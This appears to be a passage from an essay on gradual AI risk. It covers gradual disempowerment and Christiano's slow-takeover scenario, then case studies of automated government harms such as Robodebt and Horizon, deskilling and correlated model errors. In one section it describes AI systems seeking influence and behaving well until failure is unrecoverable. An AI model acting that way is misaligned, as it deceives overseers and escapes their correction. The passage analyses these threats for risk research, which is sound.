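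The precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, may not help either. If 1,000 separate uses of AI each add a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. A regulator who considers them together would probably want to stop them. But a regulator who considers each use separately would see a large benefit and a negligible risk in, say, a tool that helps doctors, and would approve it. Vredenburgh notes that the principle does not specify which approach is correct.

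### Why institutions need people

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with two reasons why institutions serve people. People deliberately influence institutions by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more and that it is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

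People earn money by making things that other people want, and spend it on things they want themselves. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly every task more cheaply, firms that kept human workers would lose business to firms that did not. Wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

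Expectations could speed this up, because someone who expects AI to take over accountancy has little reason to spend years learning it. Early wage figures could also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

States also need people, because they collect taxes from workers and rely on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with one funded by oil. An oil-funded government has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway, a partial exception, has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

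Retired people also seem to be a counterexample, because democracies pay them pensions although few of them work. They can vote, and many younger people expect to need a pension one day. But the officials who count their votes and the police who keep order are human. The example shows only that a group can keep its influence without working, not that a whole population could.

Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the erratic character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave similarly. This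 did little harm, and it still depended on people finding Sydney interesting enough to post about.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them, so people cannot rely on the state to protect them from the economy, or on culture to restrain the state. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that replace workers with AI could likewise use their profits to make further replacement legal and respectable, which would increase their profits again.

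A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If the government later cut the payments, they could not pressure it by going on strike, and AI might help the police stop protests before they started.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

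Almost anyone would call the second a catastrophe if it were permanent. The first is more debatable. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. Someone who cares mainly about how well people's lives go might accept it if people were happy. Vredenburgh, who thinks definitions of existential risk should include wellbeing as well as survival and autonomy, would also count as a catastrophe a future in which people survive but have dreadful lives.

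### Christiano's earlier version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He pointed out that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. If it used a powerful enough AI system to reduce reported crime, it might end up hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. If companies and legislatures did the same, every indicator could improve while people lost the ability to find out what was really happening.

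The second half of the post is closer to the older fears. Christiano thought training might also produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. This scenario requires AI with aims of its own, which Kulveit and colleagues do not assume.

The two also differ over speed. In the discussion under the post, Christiano said he expected an AI takeover soon after the slow stage, perhaps within about a year, mostly because of runaway technological growth, which he called the singularity. On that view, people's last chance to prevent the takeover comes during the gradual loss of control, which an onlooker might hardly notice. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require such acceleration and could take decades.

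### What each version needs

Accumulative harm can start with present AI systems, since people already use them for fraud, surveillance and automated trading. Whether they could bring a society to collapse is much less certain. Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes AI more advanced than present systems, which maintains itself and has eliminated nearly two-fifths of earlier jobs.

Full disempowerment requires AI that can outcompete people at most work, including soldiering and policing. Steady improvement would eventually produce such AI without an intelligence explosion. If AI stopped improving today, most people would probably keep much of their bargaining power, but smaller harms could keep accumulating. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both processes into one category, "gradual or accumulative loss of control", which is convenient for a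 catalogue of risks but hides this difference.

The early stages of disempowerment might need less capable AI than the later ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the people in these teams let the assistants' judgments replace their own, and the teams still outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values while people were still officially doing it.

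### Would obedient AI protect people?

One objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. If everyone had an assistant that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them about a bad law or negotiate on their behalf. The researcher Carl Shulman made an early form of this objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He thought the slow stage would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo most of the damage.

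Kulveit and colleagues answer that every AI system could do what its user asked while society moved in a direction that few people wanted. For example, a company's AI might cut staff because the shareholders want higher profits, and a minister who wants growth might have an AI draft a law that makes layoffs easier. Workers would then lose their bargaining power even though both systems did what their users asked.

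Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates, which would argue for people's interests, among their possible remedies. But even a brilliant delegate can bargain only with what its client has to offer. A clerk who has no savings and whose work employers do not want has little to offer except her vote. Owning shares might help, though Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is not enough to keep power during rapid change. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

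The objection is therefore strongest at the beginning, when people still have jobs, property and working elections. Obedient AI could help them agree on protective rules while they have the power to enforce them, but it would be much less useful if they waited until they had lost that power.

### Do societies fight back?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both theories for treating people as onlookers. They include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out resistance that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI and won limits on it.

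The charge is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI could eventually make protest ineffective. But this answer describes a late stage and does not explain why people would fail to act in the years before AI had such power.

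Resistance changes the illustrative calculation. If people react more strongly as things get worse, so that the society repairs a fifth of its accumulated damage each year, resilience levels off at 60 points, where yearly repairs match yearly losses. A shock of 45 points then never destroys the society. If it repairs only a tenth, however, resilience falls towards 20 and the shock destroys it in year 12. Adaptation protects a society only if it is strong enough, and Jedlička does not estimate its strength either. He also concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breakers' revolts were often short-lived.

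His point about differences between countries is a stronger objection to the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither has to follow the American path. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries which limit AI would fall behind those that do not. But a country could use AI widely and still share out the gains or keep people in charge of its courts and police. Competition would rule out such policies only if they left the country seriously weaker than its rivals.

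Fighting back could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect transformative AI. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless might revolt, or their governments might fight one another, before the AI exists. If his criticism is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but some of the alternatives are violent.

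### Would AI be the cause?

If a weakened society collapsed in a war or a pandemic, people might reasonably question whether it was an AI catastrophe. Christiano expected the final failure to come at a time of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states or a natural disaster, and thought it might be hard to distinguish from other kinds of breakdown. In his scenario, the influence-seeking systems left afterwards would be the sign that AI was involved, but an accumulative catastrophe might leave no such evidence.

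Whether the collapse should be called an AI catastrophe depends partly on what would have happened without AI. If AI causes 4 of the 8 points that the illustrative society loses each year, then without AI, recovery would exceed the losses and the society would survive the shock in any year. AI was therefore necessary for the collapse, even if a war set it off. If AI causes only 1 of the 8 points, the society would become vulnerable without AI too, but nine years later, in year 28 instead of year 19. Calling the collapse an AI catastrophe would then be misleading.

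Nobody can make this comparison for a real society yet, because nobody has measured AI's share of the damage. Trust in government, for instance, was falling in many countries long before chatbots existed. Not knowing AI's share makes it hard to say how much existential risk comes from AI, but it is a weaker reason to leave AI's harms alone. Preventing the loss of one point helps the illustrative society as much as restoring a lost point, whatever caused the other seven.

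## How harm arises when one institution adopts AI

Official inquiries and court cases have reconstructed how automated systems harmed people in particular institutions, though nobody can yet measure how much AI weakens a whole society. Much of the evidence comes from four affairs. In Australia, a welfare scheme known as Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2026). The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who run its branches, because accounting software called Horizon wrongly showed money missing. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud,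 most of whom were innocent.

| | Kind of software | Source of the false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2020 | Fixed rules | The rules spread earnings evenly over time and treated any mismatch with reported income as an overpayment |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, 2013–2020 | Machine learning, used to choose whom to investigate | The model gave some groups higher risk scores, and officials treated small mistakes as fraud |
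| Horizon, United Kingdom, from 1999 | Accounting software with bugs | The accounts contained shortfalls that did not exist |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules | The rules treated mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires as fraud |

### Cases that do not fit the rule

Australians on benefits who do casual work must report their income every fortnight. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how Robodebt checked those reports. The system took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it equally among the fortnights. If the average differed from what the person had reported, the system treated the person as overpaid unless they could explain the difference.

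Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. She reports her income correctly. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she left A$500 unreported in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. If that income would have reduced her benefit by A$200 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$2,600, and the department's 10 per cent "recovery fee" raises the bill to A$2,860.

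The rule works only for people with a steady income. Carney points out that the government already had data contradicting the assumption of stable incomes.

Machine learning can fail in a similar way even if nobody has written a bad rule. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, the police officers, teachers and judges who turn general policies into decisions about individuals. An official who meets a strange case can recognise that it is strange, think again about what the policy is for and then decide. A trained model applies a boundary that it learned earlier, sometimes with great confidence, and can adjust it only after somebody reports the mistake. (This is a consequence of coarse-graining, since the model cannot use a detail that its picture of the world leaves out.)

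Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed photographs of breastfeeding, and its moderators then had to decide whether the exception covered a baby who was not feeding, or an older child. The moderators could argue about the purpose of the rule before they removed anything, whereas the software that later took over much of this work only classified each picture.

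Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote before large language models became common, and the contrast is less sharp now. An official can ask a language model whether a rule suits an unusual case, and it may give a sensible answer before anyone makes a decision. It may also misread the case and still give a fluent answer. People do not always consider whether a rule suits a case either. Dutch officials, for example, applied a harsh rule to thousands of families.

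### Searching for something rare

Many institutions use AI only to choose whom to investigate. The number of innocent people it selects then depends heavily on how rare wrongdoing is.

When fraud is rare, a detection system that seems accurate can still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose an agency screens a million claims, each from a different person, and 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. There are 10,000 fraudulent claims and 990,000 honest ones, so the system flags 9,000 guilty people and 49,500 innocent ones. About 85 per cent of the people it flags are therefore innocent.

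Staff then review every flag, and anyone they do not clear can appeal within the agency and afterwards to a tribunal. Suppose each layer clears half of the innocent people who reach it and none of the guilty:

| | Guilty people | Innocent people | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the system's flag | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| After staff review | 9,000 | 24,750 | 73% |
| After the internal appeal | 9,000 | 12,375 | 58% |
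| After the tribunal | 9,000 | 6,188 | 41% |

Even after three reviews, two in five of the people still accused are innocent, and this estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everybody appeals. If only one innocent person in five asks for an internal appeal, that review clears 2,475 people instead of 12,375. The estimate also assumes that every review is equally likely to catch a mistake, but a reviewer who reads the same file as the last one will probably find the same errors convincing.

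The same system's flags would be correct much more often if fraud were common. If 10 per cent of claims were fraudulent, it would flag 90,000 guilty people and 45,000 innocent ones. An agency that overestimates fraud will therefore trust the system's flags too much. The evidence before Australia's Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite the impression ministers had given, according to a summary of its report released by the foreign affairs department, DFAT. Under their "80/20" approach, Dutch officials assumed that four-fifths of a suspect group were cheating. A Dutch House of Representatives committee of inquiry wrote in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) that this took the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents who had no means of redress.

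Screening is still useful. The system finds 9,000 of the guilty, whereas the agency would find only about 585 if it picked 58,500 people at random. A flag is a good reason to look at a claim, but not enough reason to stop someone's benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority suspended the benefits of the people its model selected and then investigated them.

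### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, according to Kyrou, compliance officers examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed that step. The department gave people an income figure and left them to prove it wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that people often had to find bank statements and payslips from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself.

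Michigan did something similar with its MiDAS system. In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants said MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and penalized up to four times the disputed benefits. MiDAS also repeated Australia's mistake of spreading people's earnings evenly over a period.

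Both agencies treated a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. People fail to answer official letters because they have moved, have fallen ill or cannot understand the question, so this rule is hardest on those least able to defend themselves.

The subpostmasters also faced a legal obstacle, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault could not inspect the software, and the Post Office helpline told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. *Harm, injustice and technology* (McGuire and Renaud, 2023) concludes that the prosecutors relied almost entirely on evidence from the computer. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

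Dutch law made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. For example, a parent might receive €10,000 and have to pay €2,000 herself, but be able to prove that she paid only €1,900. A proportionate rule might take back 5 per cent of the allowance, or €500, but the tax authority could demand all €10,000.

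### Reviewers who approve by default

An institution can answer these complaints by promising that a person will check every decision. Whether that helps depends on what the person knows, how much time they have and what happens to them if they disagree.

In 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency provided a rare measurement of such errors when it published a review of its own fraud findings. Of about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. But it was a poor safeguard, since nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong.

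People who review a program's output often spend too little time on it to check it properly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, after a program had compared each diagnosis with a list of approved treatments. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna called the article biased and said that the process helped to pay doctors faster.

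Other reviewers have time but lack the knowledge to object. One Post Office investigator told the inquiry he was not "technically minded" enough to question the software, according to the Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal*. Dutch officials who checked high-risk applications by hand did not learn why the model had given a high score, so they could hardly judge whether the reason was good.

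Reviewers who do notice errors may have to fix them without any extra time. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on two years of observation at an American child welfare agency, where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into algorithms. When the tools did not work properly, decisions became inconsistent and caseworkers did extra work to compensate. Counting only the hours the software saved would leave out this extra work.

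### Vendor, agency and official

When several organisations share a system, each can know something that would have prevented the harm without being required to act on it. Horizon belonged to the Post Office, but the technology company Fujitsu built and ran it. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of the bugs and could alter branch accounts remotely, while the Post Office brought the prosecutions and for years denied that such access was possible. Michigan had bought software and services from several contractors, and claimants seeking compensation sued those companies as well as officials.

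Dividing the work within a government has a similar effect. Dutch officials gave several explanations for doing nothing, including that responsibilities were spread over several ministries, and the Dutch inquiry of 2020 rejected this excuse. In Australia, two departments ran Robodebt. Their in-house lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

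An institution may also rely on work that a contractor produced with a language model. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers. It had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in *Amato*, the 2019 Federal Court case in which the government had conceded that a Robodebt demand was unlawful. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a model from OpenAI, and refunded part of the fee.

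The government said that the review's recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, the episode is worrying, because the government had hired Deloitte to check an automated system and neither of them caught the false references before publication. A university researcher with no formal role in the matter found them. Responsibility is still easier to assign here than in the Horizon case, because Deloitte signed the review and could have looked up every reference, whichever program wrote the text.

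### Appeals that trust the output

A tribunal or court should be able to stop an error that the agency has missed. In the Netherlands, the administrative courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. The 2020 committee concluded that the courts had applied the legislation ruthlessly, beyond what it required. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), a later committee found that judges knew about the devastating results and ignored them. It also blamed parliament and the cabinet.

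An American divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, shows how an invented fact can gain authority. The husband's lawyer drafted an order for a trial judge in Georgia, and the judge signed it although it relied on two court cases that did not exist. The wife appealed. The lawyer defended the order with a brief in which 11 of the 15 cases cited were either invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals, which suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI, threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal succeeded because the higher court looked up the cases. If it had trusted the trial judge to have checked them, the two invented cases would have helped decide the dispute.

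Judges' offices have made the same mistake. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings because of serious errors. In October 2025 they told the US Senate that their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings.

Robodebt failed differently, because most of the tribunal members who considered averaging did test it. Kyrou, the tribunal's president, reports that between 2016 and 2022 its first tier questioned the method in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Terry Carney, the law professor who counted the debts, was one of the members who questioned it, and he held in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt.

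But the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The department accepted each defeat and did not mention it in later cases. One recommendation against appealing, from May 2018, included a warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read the tribunal's 2017 finding that the debts were unenforceable. The tribunal could therefore correct hundreds of individual debts without stopping the computer from producing hundreds of thousands more.

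The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the tribunal's important decisions, and Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal must publish rulings with significant legal conclusions, can compel an agency to attend a hearing and has a senior panel for problems that affect many cases. Kyrou was confident that these powers, together with the other reforms, would prevent another Robodebt. Carney is less sure, because he thinks the reforms give individuals an adequate way to correct mistakes but do little about the political and financial pressures that produce such schemes. The Dutch experience supports him, since publishing rulings doesn't help if the court agrees with the agency.

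Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, six years after the scheme ended.

### Losing the skill to check

All these safeguards depend on people who could do the work themselves. If they rely on a machine for long enough, that ability may fade. The best-known evidence comes from medicine.

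During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The study compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it.

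Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall reflects lost skill, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors would have found with the skill they had a few months earlier.

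There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of the drop in detection. The study was observational, so patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period (1,382 compared with 795), and doctors find less when they are tired or hurried. The detection rate with AI in that period was 25.3 per cent, still below the earlier unaided rate, which would be odd if doctors had merely come to depend on the tool. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

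The finding is a warning that deserves a better test, though loss of skill would be harder to study in offices than in hospitals. A hospital can count the adenomas its doctors find, but a benefits agency would have to establish the right answers in a sample of cases and ask officials to decide them without help, before and after it bought the software. If a referee in Nevada spends five years correcting drafts and writes no rulings of her own, her employer may have no way to know whether she can still write one.

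### How much of this is due to AI?

Only one of the four affairs involved a system that learned from data, though critics of AI often cite the other three as if they did too. Robodebt's rule was simple division, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that its harms were therefore predictable from the outset. Horizon had ordinary programming bugs. An institution can thus cause this kind of harm without machine learning if it treats a computer's output as proof and makes it hard for people to object.

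Even in the Netherlands, it is hard to say how much harm the model did. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, it learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using a few dozen indicators that included second nationality. NL Times reported that it also gave people on low incomes higher risk scores. The data protection authority called the processing of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020) and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The model helped to decide which families came under suspicion. But people wrote the rule that took away a whole year's allowance for a small mistake, and that rule would have ruined families even if they had been selected at random.

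Money influenced both parts. The 2024 committee found that the government expected recovered benefits to pay for the search for fraud, which gave officials an incentive to find fraud where there was none. Better software would not have removed that incentive and might have helped officials act on it.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities observes that staff following Robodebt's procedure by hand could have made the same miscalculations, but more slowly and perhaps with more room for argument. If an officer needed two hours to raise a debt and worked 1,600 hours a year, raising 794,000 debts would have taken almost 1,000 officers a full year. Some of them would probably have asked why so many honest people seemed to owe money.

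Machine learning can also hide the reason for a decision. A payroll clerk could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt's formula in a minute. Nobody could do that with a model that combines dozens of indicators, and a large language model is even harder to inspect. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, but that may not be enough for such models. Outsiders would also need to test the models on many cases and compare their errors for different groups. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could have even more disastrous effects, because of its speed and the greater difficulty of tracing failures. It also thought that AI could improve government services if agencies used it well.

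### Comparing AI with people

Those who defend AI in public offices can fairly point out that human decisions can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Unless the two judges received very different cases, at least one of them was often wrong. A more consistent AI system could be an improvement, although it could also repeat the same mistake across many cases.

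Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison with a human baseline. In New York, judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant will return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated its choices. It could have reduced missed court appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 40 per cent fewer people with no more missed appearances. The judges had apparently released many defendants whom the algorithm rated very risky and detained others who were much safer.

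A simulation leaves out what judges do with the advice. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied what happened after Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in 2011. Releases rose slightly at first, but judges then drifted back towards their old habits, and the large gains people had hoped for did not appear. Whether an algorithm helps or harms an institution therefore depends on how staff respond to its advice, as well as on its accuracy.

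The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where a randomised trial compared AI with ordinary practice among more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. Almost the same share of healthy women were called back for further tests (1.5 and 1.4 per cent), and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. Later results showed that slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, which suggests that finding the extra cancers helped.

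The Swedish programme differed from Robodebt in more than its software. A radiologist still read every scan, and a woman with a suspicious result received another examination, whereas a person flagged by Robodebt received a bill. The doctors could also learn whether they had been right, because cancers they missed usually appeared within a few years. Benefits agencies rarely get such feedback. If someone pays a false debt because she cannot find her old payslips, the agency's records look the same as if she had owed the money.

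## How harm spreads when many institutions adopt AI

Some harms arise only when many organisations adopt AI, so even an agency with perfect records would miss them. Each organisation sees only its own decisions, which may look no worse than before. But a person who deals with several of these organisations may be much worse off, and so may an industry whose firms all depend on something that none of them has to pay for.

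### One applicant and ten employers

Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten employers, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten run the same model on the same CV, either all of them reject her or none does, so the chance is one in five.

This is an example of correlated error, in which different decision-makers make the same mistake on the same case, often because they rely on the same or similar models. No employer could detect it from its own files, because each wrongly rejects about 200 of 1,000 good applicants whether or not it shares a model with the others. The ten employers together make about 2,000 wrong rejections. If they judge independently, each good applicant receives about two of these on average, but if they share a model, all ten reject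 the same 200 people. New York City makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, but auditing one employer at a time would miss this pattern.

The comparison exaggerates what AI changes, because human recruiters are not independent either. Suppose one good applicant in 20 has a career gap that puts off 90 per cent of recruiters, while the average rate of wrong rejections stays at 20 per cent. Ten recruiters working separately would all reject about one good applicant in 57. A shared model would still be worse, but by a factor of about 11 rather than two million. The risk also falls sharply if some employers don't use the shared model. If five of the ten share a model and the other five judge independently, the chance of ten rejections falls to 0.2^6, or about one in 16,000.

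A shared algorithm can also lower the average quality of the people hired, even if it ranks candidates more accurately than each firm's own recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for a simple market in which two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use either the algorithm or its own recruiter to rank the candidates. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own recruiter would have ranked the candidates independently and might have corrected a mistake in that list.

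For example, suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to an employer. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, which Kleinberg and Raghavan also consider, a firm can expect to hire someone worth this many points:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
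|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.6 points each, although they would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss in this example is less than half of one per cent, and it would disappear if the algorithm ranked the best candidate first more than about 61 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a loss is possible at any level of human skill, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in another model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

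### How similar are different models?

Employers who buy models from different companies may still face correlated error, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

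Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. Part of the similarity may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this share systemic exclusion. The measure does not distinguish unfair rejections from fair ones, and some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

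The results were different when Kim and colleagues limited the number of jobs, simulating 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model, the applicants it rated highest got many offers and could choose the jobs they liked best, and applicants who found work got better matches on average. Sending more applications also helped less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.

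Employers that share a hiring model might repeatedly reject the same people, even if total employment stays the same. The harm depends on how often the model is wrong about those people and whether they can find work another way.

The danger is greater in institutions with several layers of review, because each reviewer is supposed to catch mistakes the others miss. In the earlier example, a fraud system wrongly flagged 49,500 people, and three successive reviews each cleared half of those still flagged, leaving 6,188 falsely accused. If all three reviewers relied on the same model and missed the same cases, the second and third reviews would clear no one else, leaving 24,750 falsely accused.

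Researchers have measured correlated errors between AI models on tests, but the evidence about how these errors affect hiring comes from theorems and simulations. Kim and colleagues observe that few studies have examined real firms that share an algorithm. A regulator could collect many employers' decisions about the same applicants, before and after they adopted AI. If employers were no more likely to reject the same good applicants after adopting AI, the harm would be minor.

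### When writing becomes cheap

Courts and journals can read only a limited number of submissions, and they used to rely on the effort of writing to keep the number down. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of winning $5,000 on appeal would gain $50 on average. Few people would spend 20 hours writing an appeal for that, but many might spend ten minutes on one with a chatbot. Each would be acting reasonably, but together they could send the tribunal more appeals than it can check.

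The effort of writing also kept out people with good cases. Many Australians who received false Robodebt demands never challenged them, and a language model could have helped some of them write an appeal. More filings therefore do harm only when the people who read them fall behind or stop reading carefully. An overloaded court repairs society's mistakes more slowly, and slow repair makes accumulative risk dangerous.

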